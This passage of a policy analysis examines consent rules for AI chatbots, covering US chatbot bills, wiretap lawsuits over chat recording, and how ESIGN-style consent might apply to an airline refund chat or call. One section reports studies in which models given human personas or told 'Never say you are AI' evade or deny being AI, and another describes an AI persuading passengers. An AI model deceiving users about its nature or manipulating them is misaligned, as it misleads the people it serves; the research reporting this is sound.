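The rule on refusing is the biggest improvement, because it would prohibit the hidden "reject all" buttons that raised consent in the cookie experiments. But the bill doesn't limit repeated requests, so a company could still ask every day until the user gave in.

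ESIGN handles withdrawal of consent better than the bill does. Under the bill, a user who agrees in January to let a company train on their chats and regrets it in June has no clear way to withdraw. They can delete their history, but the company may already have trained a model on it. The bill's words "freely given," like those in Illinois's therapy law, only imply that a company can't shut out people who refuse.

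### Consent for data, notice for AI

A company would need affirmative consent to train a model on anything a user provides, or on information about the user. It could otherwise collect, record, keep or disclose a conversation only when necessary to:

- provide the service the user asked for;
- comply with the bill or another law;
- prepare the reports the bill requires;
- prevent fraud, abuse, security incidents or imminent harm.

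For other purposes, the company could record, keep or disclose an ordinary conversation only if the user consented first. If someone asked a chatbot for a lasagna recipe, the company could use the request to provide the recipe, but would need that person's consent before passing the chat to a supermarket.

The bill's general ban also covers "processing" a conversation, but its exception for consent omits processing. Training is a form of processing, so on a literal reading the bill would forbid the training that it elsewhere allows with consent. A court would probably reject that reading because it would make the training provision pointless.

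At the start of each conversation, and at "reasonably regular intervals" in a long one, the company would have to disclose that the user is talking to a chatbot. The chatbot could not falsely claim to be human or a licensed professional. The company would also have to disclose whether and when people oversee or review the conversation.

In remarks published by Capitol Releases, Kelly described calling a cable company soon after introducing the bill and being convinced that the voice was artificial. Questioning it apparently brought a real person onto the line. The bill would not have entitled Kelly to speak to a person. It might not have covered the call at all, because its definition of a chatbot excludes services that give only predetermined or "contextualized" replies and can't discuss topics outside a narrow purpose.

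### Why the sponsors may have split the two

The sponsors have explained why people should know they are talking to an AI but not why notice is enough, so any explanation of the split is an inference. In *Kelly Introduces Bipartisan Senior Chatbot Protection Act*, Senator Mark Kelly said seniors need to know when they are talking to a machine, what its limits are and how companies use their information.

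One possibility is that people can respond to a notice about AI by closing the window, but they can't see a company training on their words and may be unable to undo it. Users also give up less by refusing training, since they can keep chatting. If they refuse the AI in a chatbot app, they have nothing left to use, so asking permission would only repeat the choice they made by opening the app.

These are good reasons to require only notice when someone deliberately opens a chatbot, but they are weaker when a company has replaced its helpline with a chatbot.

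The Senate bill requires consent for data but only notice for AI, and its drafters may also have picked up that difference by borrowing wording from another text. Much of the bill's definition matches a model bill that consumer groups published in January 2026, which has the same two requirements. But the model bill's drafters borrowed from existing laws and bills where they could, so both texts may have an older source.

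### Health, money and legal decisions

The bill has stricter rules for a "high-stakes decision", meaning one that affects a person's health, safety, financial security or independence and may have significant or irreversible consequences. The decision must also concern health care, estate planning, guardianship, or moving money or disclosing financial information, though the FTC could add comparable categories.

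The extra rules apply when a user seeks or receives advice tailored to someone's circumstances. A user who asks what an annuity is would not trigger them, but one who asks whether to put $80,000 of retirement savings into an annuity would. The chatbot would then have to disclose that:

- it is not a licensed professional;
- the user should not rely on it alone, and should check with a professional or someone they trust;
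- professional privilege, which can keep conversations with a lawyer or doctor out of court, doesn't protect the chat.

The chatbot could then continue advising the user. In a crisis, such as when the user mentions suicide or a medical emergency, it would have to refer them to suitable help and could not advise them on changing their medication.

The stricter treatment would also bar a company from keeping or disclosing these conversations for other purposes, even if the user consented. *Senior Chatbot Protection Act* (2026), a summary by the bill's sponsor, Senator Mark Kelly, describes limits on using them for advertising, profiling or training "without clear consent", but the bill provides no way to give that consent.

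A flat ban protects people who would agree to anything while frightened or ill. But if an AI gave a user dangerous medical advice, the ban would probably also stop the user from volunteering that chat to help the company train a better model. It would be awkward to apply, since a conversation about gardening can turn to medication halfway through. A company that had got consent at the start would need to check the whole conversation before using any of it.

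### Penalties and the chance to fix a violation

The FTC and state officials would enforce the bill, with penalties of up to $50,000 for each knowing or reckless violation of its consumer protections. The bill gives individual users no new right to sue, but it preserves their existing claims.

Before acting on a company's first violation, the FTC would have to give the company written notice and 60 days to fix the problem. If the company fixed it and certified in writing that the violation would not happen again, the FTC could not seek civil penalties. This protection would not apply to violations that involved intentional deception, created a substantial risk of imminent harm, or were repeated or ongoing.

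Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 people's chats without asking, and the FTC writes to it on March 1. If the company stops by April 30, it might pay no penalty to the FTC and keep the trained model, since the bill doesn't define what counts as a cure. The FTC could argue that the violation was ongoing and so didn't qualify for the cure period. But most failures to get consent continue until someone complains, so under that argument the cure period would rarely apply. Only the FTC has to offer the 60 days, so a state attorney general could sue sooner.

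Companies might also have to comply before the FTC has explained exactly how. Most of the consumer protections would take effect 180 days after enactment, but the FTC would have a year to write rules and sample disclosures.

### The People-First Chatbot Bill

The January model bill came from the Consumer Federation of America, the privacy group EPIC and the children's advocacy group Fairplay. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) defines affirmative consent in the same core terms as the Senate bill but closes more loopholes. The request for consent must be accessible to people with disabilities and available in every language the chatbot offers. As in Illinois, accepting general terms of use, closing a pop-up or agreeing because of deception does not count as consent. The model bill also excludes agreement obtained through manipulative design.

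Representatives Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Greg Casar of Texas, both Democrats, introduced a version in Congress on July 9. The U.S. House of Representatives' *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026) differs from the model in several ways:

| Subject | January model | July House bill |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Any automated system that simulates conversation | Excludes services limited to contextualized replies on a narrow subject |
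| Keeping chat logs | Usually up to 10 years | Usually up to 5 years |
| Users' control of chat logs | Download | Download and delete |
| Parental consent | Under 13 or under 18, as each state chooses | Under 18 |
| Customer service | No separate rule | AI disclosure at the start and a US-based human on request |

Both versions require adults' consent before a company trains on their chats, and ban training on minors' chats altogether. Unlike the Senate bill, they expressly prohibit charging more or providing worse service to people who refuse. They also ban using chat logs to choose advertisements, even if the user agrees.

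Adults would only be told that they are talking to an AI, before its first output, every hour after that and whenever they ask. But for minors, the House bill comes close to requiring opt-in consent to the conversation itself. A company that knows or should know that a user is under 18 could not process the user's chat log without a parent's affirmative consent. The bill's definition of a chat log includes whatever the user types, and a chatbot can't answer a message without processing it. Read literally, the bill would require a parent to consent before the chatbot could reply.

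The customer service provision applies only when a business uses an "artificial intelligence chatbot". The narrower definition of that term could exclude a bank's assistant that discusses only accounts, which the model's broader definition would have included.

The House bill would let individuals sue for actual damages or up to $10,000 per data violation, whichever is greater, and a court could multiply the award by up to five if the company acted willfully. A customer who asked for a human and didn't get one could not claim a fixed sum and would have to prove actual damages or seek a court order.

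### What supporters and industry argue

Supporters of the House bill mainly want companies to be accountable for chatbots as products. EPIC (2026) compares a harmful chatbot to a charger that starts a fire. The best argument for the bill's consent rule comes from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. She points out in Congresswoman Valerie Foushee's *Reps. Foushee, Casar Introduce Legislation to Protect Children and Americans’ Privacy* (2026) that people often share personal information to get useful answers, which can give a persuasive system extensive knowledge about their lives. Someone who describes their debts to get help with a budget hasn't necessarily agreed to other uses of that information.

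The case for the Senate bill is more about age. In the Alliance for Retired Americans' *Alliance Praises New Legislation Establishing Guardrails to Protect Older Americans* (2026), director Richard Fiesta praised the bill for recognizing the "unique risks" that chatbots can pose to older people. Kelly cites the $7.7 billion that Americans over 60 reported losing to internet crime in 2025, but that figure isn't specific to chatbots, and scammers are unlikely to obey a disclosure law. Kelly's other example is more relevant. A cognitively impaired 76-year-old man died while traveling to meet a woman who was actually a Meta chatbot.

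In testimony, trade groups objected to Maryland's SB 827 and its House counterpart. SB 827 is based on the People-First model, according to EPIC. CCIA (2026), which represents communications and technology firms, argued that the bill's consent rules would conflict with a state privacy law that had taken effect only in October 2025. It also argued that the advertising ban would remove the main source of revenue for free AI services, and that people would ignore repeated warnings as they ignore cookie notices.

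The first complaint is reasonable, since a company should not need two kinds of consent for the same data. The House bill would not fully solve this, because it leaves equally protective state laws in place. The advertising objection also has some merit, because an adult who would rather see targeted ads than pay for a subscription could not make that choice, even if asked clearly and fairly.

The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, objected to requiring consent for training even when the system is low-risk, such as a tool that organizes files. But the sensitivity of training data doesn't depend on how risky the tool is, since a program that sorts documents may read someone's medical records.

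The industry is much less hostile to AI disclosure. The Chamber of Progress (2026) called it "reasonable and something the industry already practices widely". It objected to hourly pop-ups and saw no evidence that they help.

Neither federal bill had left committee as of the latest summer records. LegiScan's *US SB5117* (2026) lists only the Senate bill's referral to the Commerce Committee. The House bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless Congress passes them first. Lawmakers had introduced the model bill in seven states by July, according to Fairplay's *People-First Chatbot Act Introduced in US House* (2026). Maryland's Senate held a hearing on its version on March 12, and the Maryland General Assembly's *Consumer Protection and Product Liability* (2026) listed no further action by late May.

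### When recording a chat becomes wiretapping

While these bills are pending, people are already suing over chat data under much older laws. Chatbot wiretap cases against companies that use AI rose from 2 in 2021 to 30 in 2025, according to a count by the law firm Baker Botts (2026). Many of these cases rely on the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA), which prohibits a third party from intercepting a private communication without everyone's consent and allows claims of $5,000 per violation.

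Suppose a customer types a question into a shoe shop's chat window, which runs on another company's AI. The shop is a party to the conversation. Crowell & Moring's *Ninth Circuit Affirms that CIPA Only Applies to Third-Party Eavesdropping* explains that a party can't be liable for eavesdropping on its own conversation. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held this in a 2025 case about software that tracked visitors to Papa John's website. It is harder to say whether the AI company is an outsider listening in.

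Some courts treat a software supplier as an extension of the business that hired it, much like a tape recorder. Others treat it as a third party if it is capable of using the conversation for its own purposes, such as training. Federal trial courts in northern California have favored the capability test in several AI cases:

- In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who had called companies including Verizon and Hulu sued Google, whose AI supported those companies' customer service. In February 2025 the court let the case continue because Google could have used the calls to benefit itself, whether or not it had, according to ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025).
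- In *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, the judge expressly chose the capability test in August 2025 and let claims against the maker of an AI pizza-ordering assistant continue, as Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025) reports.
- In August 2026 Dinzeo (2026), in *AI changes the conversation around California’s wiretap law*, reported that another judge had refused to dismiss wiretapping claims against Otter.ai, a transcription company.

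The Ninth Circuit has been harder on plaintiffs. In *Gutierrez v. Converse*, decided in July 2025, a customer sued Converse over the outside vendor that ran its website chat. Fisher Phillips' *Federal Appeals Court Hands Out Win in Website Chat Wiretap Case* explains that Converse won because the customer had no proof that the vendor had read the messages or tried to.

The Ninth Circuit's decision in *Gutierrez v. Converse Inc* (2025) can be reconciled with *Ambriz* because the cases were at different stages. The callers in *Ambriz* needed only a plausible claim, while the plaintiff in *Gutierrez* needed evidence. The capability to use a conversation may be enough to make a supplier a third party, but a plaintiff still has to show that the supplier intercepted or tried to read something. The court also marked its *Gutierrez* opinion "not for publication", so it isn't binding precedent.

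Plaintiffs in federal court must also show a real injury. *The Collapse of Capability Theory* (Aiello, 2025) contrasts *Ambriz* with *Popa v. Microsoft*, in which the Ninth Circuit held that routine website tracking caused no actual harm. A chat about an illness reveals far more than a record of clicks, so *Popa* may not rule out many chatbot suits.

People who talk directly to an AI company's own chatbot will probably have a weaker case. In October 2025 the Ninth Circuit rejected wiretap claims against Gen Digital by users of its browser security tool. According to Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Wiretap Claims Based on Party Exception* (2025), the court doubted that the tool could work unless the company received some of their browsing data. Similarly, someone who types a question into ChatGPT is sending it to OpenAI. Dinzeo notes that courts are already considering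 wiretap claims over ChatGPT and Grok.

### Is it consent to keep chatting?

Telling customers "You are chatting with an AI" does not get their consent to be recorded or inform them that another company receives their messages. Baker Botts warns that a company can comply with California's companion chatbot law and still lack the prior consent that wiretap law requires for recording.

In *Javier v. Assurance IQ*, an unpublished decision, the Ninth Circuit held that the California Invasion of Privacy Act requires consent before recording begins. ArentFox Schiff's *Timing Is Everything* concludes that companies should get specific consent before they turn on a chatbot that records.

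*Javier* doesn't establish whether a banner followed by continued chatting is consent, and courts decided the main 2025 and 2026 cases on other grounds. Suppose the shoe shop's chat window opens with the line "Our AI provider records this chat and uses it for training. By continuing, you agree." If recording starts only after the customer has had a chance to read it, the timing is probably acceptable. The shop would still have to persuade a court that the customer noticed the line and that typing a question about shoes showed agreement.

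Under the Senate bill, the same banner would clearly fail as consent to training, because continued use doesn't count as consent. The shop could reduce its risk under both by asking about recording and training separately before the chat began, with "yes" and "no" buttons of equal size, and by still letting customers who refused training use the chat.

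## ESIGN's consent steps applied to a conversation

Under ESIGN, a company asks for consent first and delivers a document later. In a chat, the consent request and the service appear in the same window, and people respond to both by typing.

Suppose an airline cancels a passenger's $400 flight two days before departure and offers a $450 voucher. The passenger opens the chat on the airline's website, which displays the prompt, "You are about to chat with an AI system. Continue with the AI, or wait about 15 minutes for a person?" Each answer has a button. The passenger ignores both buttons and types, "I want a refund, not a voucher."

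US law already requires affirmative consent to the voucher. The U.S. Code's *Refunds for cancelled or significantly delayed or changed flights* lets an airline offer one only with a clear notice of its terms and of the right to a full refund. A passenger who hasn't responded by the scheduled departure date counts as having asked for the refund. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Affirmative acceptance of an offer of alternative compensation* (2024) also bars an airline from treating a passenger as having accepted a voucher unless the passenger "affirmatively agrees" to it. Cozen O'Connor's *DOT Signals Deregulatory Shift for Aviation Consumer Protection* (2026) reports that the Transportation Department has stopped enforcing the refund rules for some renumbered flights and plans to change the definition of a cancellation, but neither step affects this passenger yet.

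A person who says nothing about the voucher therefore gets a $400 refund. The result of saying nothing about the AI would depend on the rule lawmakers chose.

### Typing past the prompt

| Rule | What happens after the passenger types | How the passenger reaches a person |
|---|---|---|
| Notice-only | The AI answers | Only if another law or the airline's own policy provides one |
| Opt-out | The AI answers | By pressing the button for a person |
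| Opt-in | The AI can't answer, and the prompt stays on the screen | By pressing the button, or by default if the law treats silence as a choice to wait |
| Opt-in with demonstration | The same, and pressing "continue" isn't enough until the passenger also passes a short check | The same |

The notice-only and opt-out rules look identical to this passenger, because the only difference is that the opt-out rule guarantees a way to refuse, and someone typing past the prompt has probably not noticed that option.

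Under the opt-in rule, the airline's AI is not allowed to answer a passenger's message until the passenger consents. Under ESIGN, a bank that hears nothing keeps mailing paper, but a chat has no existing service to fall back on. Lawmakers would have to say whether a passenger who doesn't respond to the consent request joins the queue for a person or gets no reply. Joining the queue is closer to ESIGN, because the passenger is still served without consenting.

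The message can also start a legal deadline. An airline has seven business days from the request to refund a ticket bought with a credit card. An opt-in rule should make clear that the airline has received the request even though its AI can't reply. Otherwise, the rule could delay refunds.

For a task this simple, the alternative to an AI could be a web page with a "refund my ticket" button rather than a person. The page would cost the airline very little and leave employees free to help passengers whose problems a form can't handle.

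### What the passenger would give up

Under ESIGN, an existing customer who refuses electronic records still gets the paper records that another law requires. But a customer who refuses to talk to an AI usually has no similar right to deal with a person, because no general law grants one.

Airlines are an exception because they must provide live agents, but they can do so by telephone or text message alone. A passenger who refuses the AI in the chat window may therefore have to call or text instead. Other businesses, such as shoe shops, might offer no help to customers who refuse the AI.

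When a shop has only a chatbot, asking customers for consent to talk to it could be worse than not asking. *Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice* (Seymour, Coté and Such, 2023) quotes the UK data protection regulator's advice that asking for consent is "misleading and inherently unfair" if a company would use the person's data whatever they said. The advice is about personal data, but it applies equally well to the chatbot. A plain notice would be more honest than a prompt with a "no" button that closes the window.

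Lawmakers could avoid this by copying ESIGN's structure more closely. Wherever another law entitles a consumer to a live agent, a company could substitute an AI only with the consumer's affirmative consent. Lawmakers would not need to create a new right to a human agent, and a consumer who refused the AI would still be entitled to one. But the rule would cover only the few industries that have such laws, and companies elsewhere could go on using AI without asking.

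### What the airline would have to explain

Most of the statement that ESIGN requires before consent has a reasonable counterpart in a chat:

| ESIGN requires the company to explain | The airline would explain |
|---|---|
| Any option to receive paper | Whether a person is available, and how long the wait is |
| The right to withdraw, and the consequences | How to switch to a person later, and whether that means joining the back of the queue |
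| Whether consent covers one transaction or a category of records | Whether a yes covers this chat only or future ones too |
| How to get a paper copy, and any fee | How to get a transcript |
| The hardware and software needed | What the AI can and can't do, such as approve a refund |

The last pair is the loosest match but probably the most useful to the passenger. Customers learn from ESIGN's hardware statement what could make the electronic version useless to them. An AI that can discuss refunds but can't approve one is useless in a similar way, and most people would want to know that before spending ten minutes with it.

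The airline also has to keep the statement short, such as five lines that fit on a phone screen. Customers would dismiss five paragraphs without reading them, as they do with cookie banners.

### A yes that differs from an ordinary reply

Under ESIGN, agreeing to receive electronic statements is a separate act from reading one. In a chat, the passenger types both to consent and to use the service. If the passenger types "ok, my booking number is 48213", the "ok" could be an answer to the consent prompt or just a way of starting a sentence. Under the 2026 Senate bill's rule that continued use isn't consent, giving the booking number wouldn't count as consent, but it would still be unclear whether the "ok" did.

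The airline can remove the ambiguity by locking the text box until the passenger presses a button. This adds one click and prevents the passenger from typing a message without responding to the prompt.

Who asks for consent also matters because an AI, unlike the PDFs a bank sends its customers, can itself ask a passenger to accept an AI. By then the conversation has already started, and the AI may be persuasive. It could truthfully say, "I can probably sort this out in two minutes, and my colleagues are very busy tonight." To prevent this, the law could require the airline to ask in fixed wording and keep the AI out of the chat until the passenger chooses.

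### Whether the AI admits what it is

Some passengers will press the button without reading it and wonder later whether they are talking to a person. Such uncertainty seems to be common. *RealityTest* (2026), a benchmark from the UK's AI Security Institute, surveyed 503 British adults, and 62.6 percent said they had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI. Most of the experiences they described involved customer service.

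The researchers then gave 784 people in 49 countries a series of ambiguous conversations and asked what they would say next to find out. Only 31 percent of the replies were direct questions. Others were questions about the speaker's life ("Are you married?") or tests, such as a request for a video call. More than a third of the replies included no attempt to find out, even though participants were told to try.

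Asking a chatbot directly whether it is AI doesn't always work either. The researchers put people's direct questions to 17 text models and 6 speech models, each playing a role such as a bank's service agent, with no instructions about disclosure. The share of answers disclosing that the system was AI ranged from 8 to 92 percent across the text models and from 10 to 57 percent across the speech models. It was 13 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 86 percent for its later GPT-5.1. The wording of the question explained more of the variation than the choice of model, so two passengers who ask the same thing in different words may get different answers from the same chatbot.

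A company can also instruct a model not to disclose that it is an AI. In *RealityTest*, adding the sentence "Never say you are AI" reduced disclosure by the best-performing models to between 3 and 27 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from close to 90 percent with no role or special instructions to below 5 percent. According to thezvi's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave tells it never to deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know, even while playing a character. The low disclosure rate doesn't necessarily conflict with that rule, because *RealityTest* counts an evasive answer as a failure to disclose even if the model never denies being an AI. But a passenger who gets an evasive answer still doesn't know whether they are talking to an AI.

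Other experiments found the same pattern:

- Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure By Design*, tested six text models. Most disclosed almost every time as a plain assistant but less than half the time after an instruction as simple as "You are female called Jane who is 20 years old." With an order to hide that they were AI, all six fell below 1.5 percent.
- *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) asked 16 open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download them, about their knowledge and expertise. They acknowledged being AI in more than 99 percent of answers under neutral instructions, but in only 36.2 percent when playing professionals such as financial advisors.
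- *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, instructed three commercial models to keep up a human persona. Researchers then challenged them 300 times with questions such as "Are you a bot?" None ever admitted to being an AI.

Some newer models may do better. Still, an airline that calls its chatbot Jane and tells it to behave like a member of the service team could unintentionally make it less honest. A specific instruction could partly correct this. In the study of professional personas, the line "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised disclosure from 22.7 to 66.6 percent, while a general instruction to be honest raised it only to 26.2 percent.

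The fixed prompt therefore has to tell passengers that they're talking to an AI, because a consent rule can't rely on the AI to say so. A label should also stay on the screen. Gausen and colleagues make a good case that labels aren't enough, because a dishonest company can leave them out and a telephone call has no screen to put them on. They want developers to build honest answers into the model itself. Until developers manage that, the law should hold the airline responsible for a false or evasive answer, since one sentence in the airline's instructions can undo the developer's work.

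### Can a passenger demonstrate understanding?

ESIGN's demonstration clause works because opening a file proves that the customer can open it. Similarly, a passenger who types into a chat proves that they can use it. But no act that simple proves that they understand what an AI is, that it may confidently misstate a refund policy, or that it can't approve the refund they want.

But ESIGN doesn't require understanding either. A customer who opens the bank's sample PDF doesn't have to read it. A rule requiring passengers to show that they understood AI would be considerably stricter than the ESIGN rule it's based on.

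Hine's *Informed Digital Consent for Use of AI Systems* supports that stricter approach. Hine argues that people can't validly consent to an AI system without understanding its likely effects, and suggests that they demonstrate that understanding by completing a short educational module, much as new drivers take lessons and a test. Hine was writing about systems such as social media feeds, which influence people for years, and acknowledges that no single module would suit every user. Requiring a course for a $400 refund would be excessive.

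A one-question check is more realistic. After reading that an employee must approve refunds over $300, the passenger could answer "Can this AI approve your refund?" This would test whether they understood a fact that matters to them, whereas "Are you talking to an AI?" would only test whether they had read the previous line. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) describes a similar check. Before older adults tried a voice assistant, researchers told them that it was neither human nor a medical professional and confirmed that they had understood. Those participants had agreed to a three-day study, though, and a stranded passenger is in more of a hurry.

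A chatbot might explain the choice better than a written statement. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Inform the uninformed*, compared a standard online consent form with a chatbot called Rumi that went through the same form section by section and answered questions. Among the 238 participants, those who used Rumi remembered and understood more of the form and felt their relationship with the researchers was more equal. But a standard form is easy to improve on. Xiao and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 65 percent of people spent less than 30 seconds on a form that should have taken about seven minutes to read.

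Conversation has also had fairly encouraging results in medical studies. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI*, a systematic review, describes a randomized trial on coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. Patients who could ask a language model questions understood the risks better than those who had only the usual talk with a physician, and the two groups were about equally satisfied. In another study in the review, participants discussed a surgical procedure with GPT-4 for 15 to 20 minutes. Seventy-one percent felt informed enough to decide, but only 57 percent felt respected.

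The evidence is weaker when the AI only rewrites the form. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* reports that GPT-4 lowered a set of hospital consent forms from a college reading level to about ninth grade. None of the studies of rewritten documents that the paper reviewed showed that patients understood more. In one, reviewers rated the simplified version's description of the risks lower than the original's.

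AI explanations can also be wrong. *Quality, readability, and information fidelity* compared consent texts written by AI and by physicians for 70 rheumatology patients. Doctors who didn't know who had written each text rated the AI's higher, with a median score of 60 versus 50 for the physicians'. But 27.1 percent of the AI's texts contained invented information, while none of the physicians' did. Readers have no easy way to spot invented information in a clear, confident explanation.

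An AI could help write the check questions. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes a study in which GPT-4 turned cancer trial consent forms into multiple-choice questions that agreed with human annotations more than 85 percent of the time. GPT-4 made mistakes when it went beyond the source text. The airline needs only a few questions for all its passengers, so an employee could review every question.

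Using a chatbot to obtain consent to a chatbot is circular, because the passenger would have to talk to the AI to decide whether to talk to it. These studies didn't face that problem, since their participants were consenting to research or surgery. The airline would also profit from a yes. A sensible compromise is to give every passenger the same fixed statement and question, and let the AI explain further only when asked. Passengers who answer wrong should be referred to a person or a form, because ending the chat would shut out the people most likely to need help, including some with dementia or limited English.

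### When the chat changes after the yes

ESIGN requires fresh consent only after certain changes in technology. A chat can change in more ways than that, and within minutes.

Suppose the passenger agrees to use the AI for the refund. An employee joins the chat to approve the refund, then leaves, and the AI takes over again in the same window. The passenger mentions a missed hospital appointment and asks about wheelchair assistance on a later flight. Overnight, the airline replaces the model with one that can bargain over compensation, and the chat resumes the next morning.

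Asking for consent at each of these points would be tiresome. The experts whom Seymour and colleagues consulted for their 2023 study expected regular renewal to lead to fatigue and inattention, and one thought that asking once should be enough. A few distinctions would remove most of the requests:

- When the AI replaces the employee, the passenger needs a clear notice, because they may think the employee is still there. If the original yes covered the whole refund, they don't need to agree again.
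- When the subject turns to health, the airline should ask again, because agreeing to an AI for a refund says little about medical details.
- When the airline changes the model, it should ask again only if the AI gains new powers or another company starts to receive the messages. Few passengers could make anything of a version number.

ESIGN's rule on withdrawing consent applies well to a chat. Any message that plainly asks for a person should count as a withdrawal, and the "reasonable period" for acting on it would be minutes. Withdrawal wouldn't undo what came before, so a passenger who had already accepted the voucher would not get the $400 back merely by asking for a person.

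The provision that keeps a contract enforceable when a company mishandles electronic consent fits conversations less well. It made sense for documents because a loan has the same terms on paper and in a PDF, but an AI can influence which terms a customer accepts. If the airline's AI persuades a passenger to take the voucher without first getting consent to the conversation, the passenger should have at least a few days to undo the deal.

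### The same refund by telephone

Now suppose the passenger calls the airline instead. The best research on spoken consent comes from an earlier generation of technology. In 2021 Amazon began letting people approve data sharing on its Alexa voice assistant by speaking. Before that, they had to open a phone app. If someone asked an outside company's ride service for a taxi, Alexa listed the data the service requested and asked them to say "I approve" or "no".

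Seymour, Coté and Such (2022), in *Can you meaningfully consent in eight seconds?*, identified four problems with how Alexa asked for consent by voice. Alexa repeated its question after eight seconds, which put pressure on people to answer. The sample exchange took about twenty seconds to read aloud, yet it named only the service and the data. People could give consent by voice but couldn't withdraw it that way. Alexa's official request sounded exactly like the outside company's speech, so a dishonest company could imitate it.

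In a 2023 study, Seymour and colleagues asked eight experts to rate 41 possible requirements for spoken consent by how relevant, practical and usable they were. The experts strongly supported seven. Consent should require a clear affirmative statement, and people should be able to withdraw it by voice. The request should be in a distinct voice and explain how to withdraw and whether the service will track the user. The other two requirements concerned written privacy policies. The experts couldn't agree on how much more the request should say aloud. This is a good checklist, but the panel was small, worked from European law and included no ordinary users, so the study doesn't show that people would understand such a request.

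Today's voice systems can converse far more flexibly than Alexa could in 2021, but callers still can't skim speech or glance back at it. The airline could play a recording in a voice that its AI never uses: "An AI agent can take your refund request now. The wait for a person is about 15 minutes. To use the AI, say 'AI agent'. If you say nothing, you will stay in line for a person." Asking for a distinctive phrase keeps the airline from mistaking a puzzled "yes?" for agreement.

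An opt-in rule is easier to apply on the phone than in the chat window, because a caller who says nothing is already on hold. Callers also don't face an eight-second deadline, since they can change their minds at any time while they wait. But if the airline offers live agents only by text message, it has no telephone queue to leave callers in.

The larger difficulty is that the caller has nothing to keep afterwards. ESIGN's consumer provision doesn't count speech as an electronic record. Section 101(e) of the law lets courts disregard an electronic version of a legally required written record if the people entitled to keep it can't store and accurately reproduce it. The airline could meet the same standard by texting or emailing the statement and the caller's answer to the caller before the AI starts. A recording in the airline's files wouldn't be enough, because the caller might not be able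 to get a copy.

### A passenger who sends an AI

The passenger may not want to talk to anyone, and could tell their own AI agent to get the refund. When the airline's prompt appears, the passenger's agent presses "continue".

Section 101(h) of ESIGN lets automated agents help form contracts, but the consumer provision requires that "the consumer" has affirmatively consented, and it doesn't specify whether software can consent on the consumer's behalf. If a passenger's agent presses the consent button and the passenger never sees the prompt, the airline has a record of consent even though the passenger wasn't informed.

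This hardly matters for the AI disclosure, which exists so that people don't mistake a machine for a human, because no human is listening here. It matters much more if the airline's AI then offers $500 in vouchers and the agent accepts. The voucher rule requires the consumer to agree, so a court would have to decide whether "get my refund" gave the agent authority to accept vouchers instead.

Passengers could handle this with standing instructions, such as "You may talk to company AIs about refunds, but ask me before you accept anything except cash." The experts in the 2023 study liked the idea of letting people set general data-sharing rules in advance, because they would then get fewer requests. Some warned that consent under Europe's privacy law must be tied to a specific purpose, so "agree to everything" wouldn't qualify. Seymour and colleagues want the law to give third parties more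 room to consent on people's behalf, but they cite earlier research in which about half of users still wanted to decide for themselves.

Researchers have only begun to study how people supervise such agents. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes an experiment in which 16 people each completed nine tasks with permission prompts from an AI agent, and the software recorded every decision. Thirteen of them already used AI agents at least once a week, so the group was not typical of airline passengers.

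Passengers' AI agents could also make the human alternative harder to provide. A 15-minute wait deters many people from asking for a person, but it would hardly deter software. If thousands of passengers told their AI agents to hold for a human, the airline's employees would spend much of their day talking to machines, and passengers who made their own calls would wait longer. The airline could reasonably ask to reserve its employees for human callers, but it would then need a way to distinguish those callers from AI agents.

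### What refusal gets under each rule

| Rule | What it protects | When it asks | What refusal gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESIGN | Access to information the law requires in writing | Before electronic records replace paper | Usually paper, though a company can turn away a new customer |
| SEC proposal | The same | Never, but people who get paper receive two notices first | Free paper |
| EU cookie rule | Control over tracking | Before tracking starts | Usually the same page without tracking |
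| AI disclosure laws | Knowing that the other side is an AI | Never | Only the chance to leave |
| US rule on artificial-voice calls | Freedom from intrusion | Before the call | No call |
| Human-alternative laws | Access to a person | Never, so the customer has to request one | A person, sometimes only after the AI has failed |
| Illinois therapy law | Privacy of therapy sessions | Before AI records or transcribes one | A session without AI recording, if the therapist continues |
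| Senate chatbot bill | Control over the use of chats for training | Before training | Probably the same chatbot |
| Airline voucher rule | Money the airline owes | When the airline offers a voucher | A full refund |

When a rule requires companies to get consent first, a customer who refuses usually gets something the company can supply cheaply, such as a paper statement, or already owes, such as an airline refund. An employee's time is expensive, and in most industries companies don't owe it to anyone. An opt-in rule for AI chats would have to require companies to provide an employee, let them offer a form or another cheap substitute, or apply only where customers already have a right to talk to a person.

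The rules also differ in how soon the possible harm could follow the question. Passengers answer a prompt at the start of a chat before they know what the AI will say or offer. Under the voucher rule, the airline asks when they could lose $400 and tells them what they would give up. So even under a notice-only rule for AI, the passenger who typed past the AI prompt is protected against losing the refund by accident, because the airline still needs a clear yes to the voucher. That protection would fail if the AI misdescribed the voucher and the passenger agreed to it. It also doesn't help someone who didn't want to discuss the matter with a machine.
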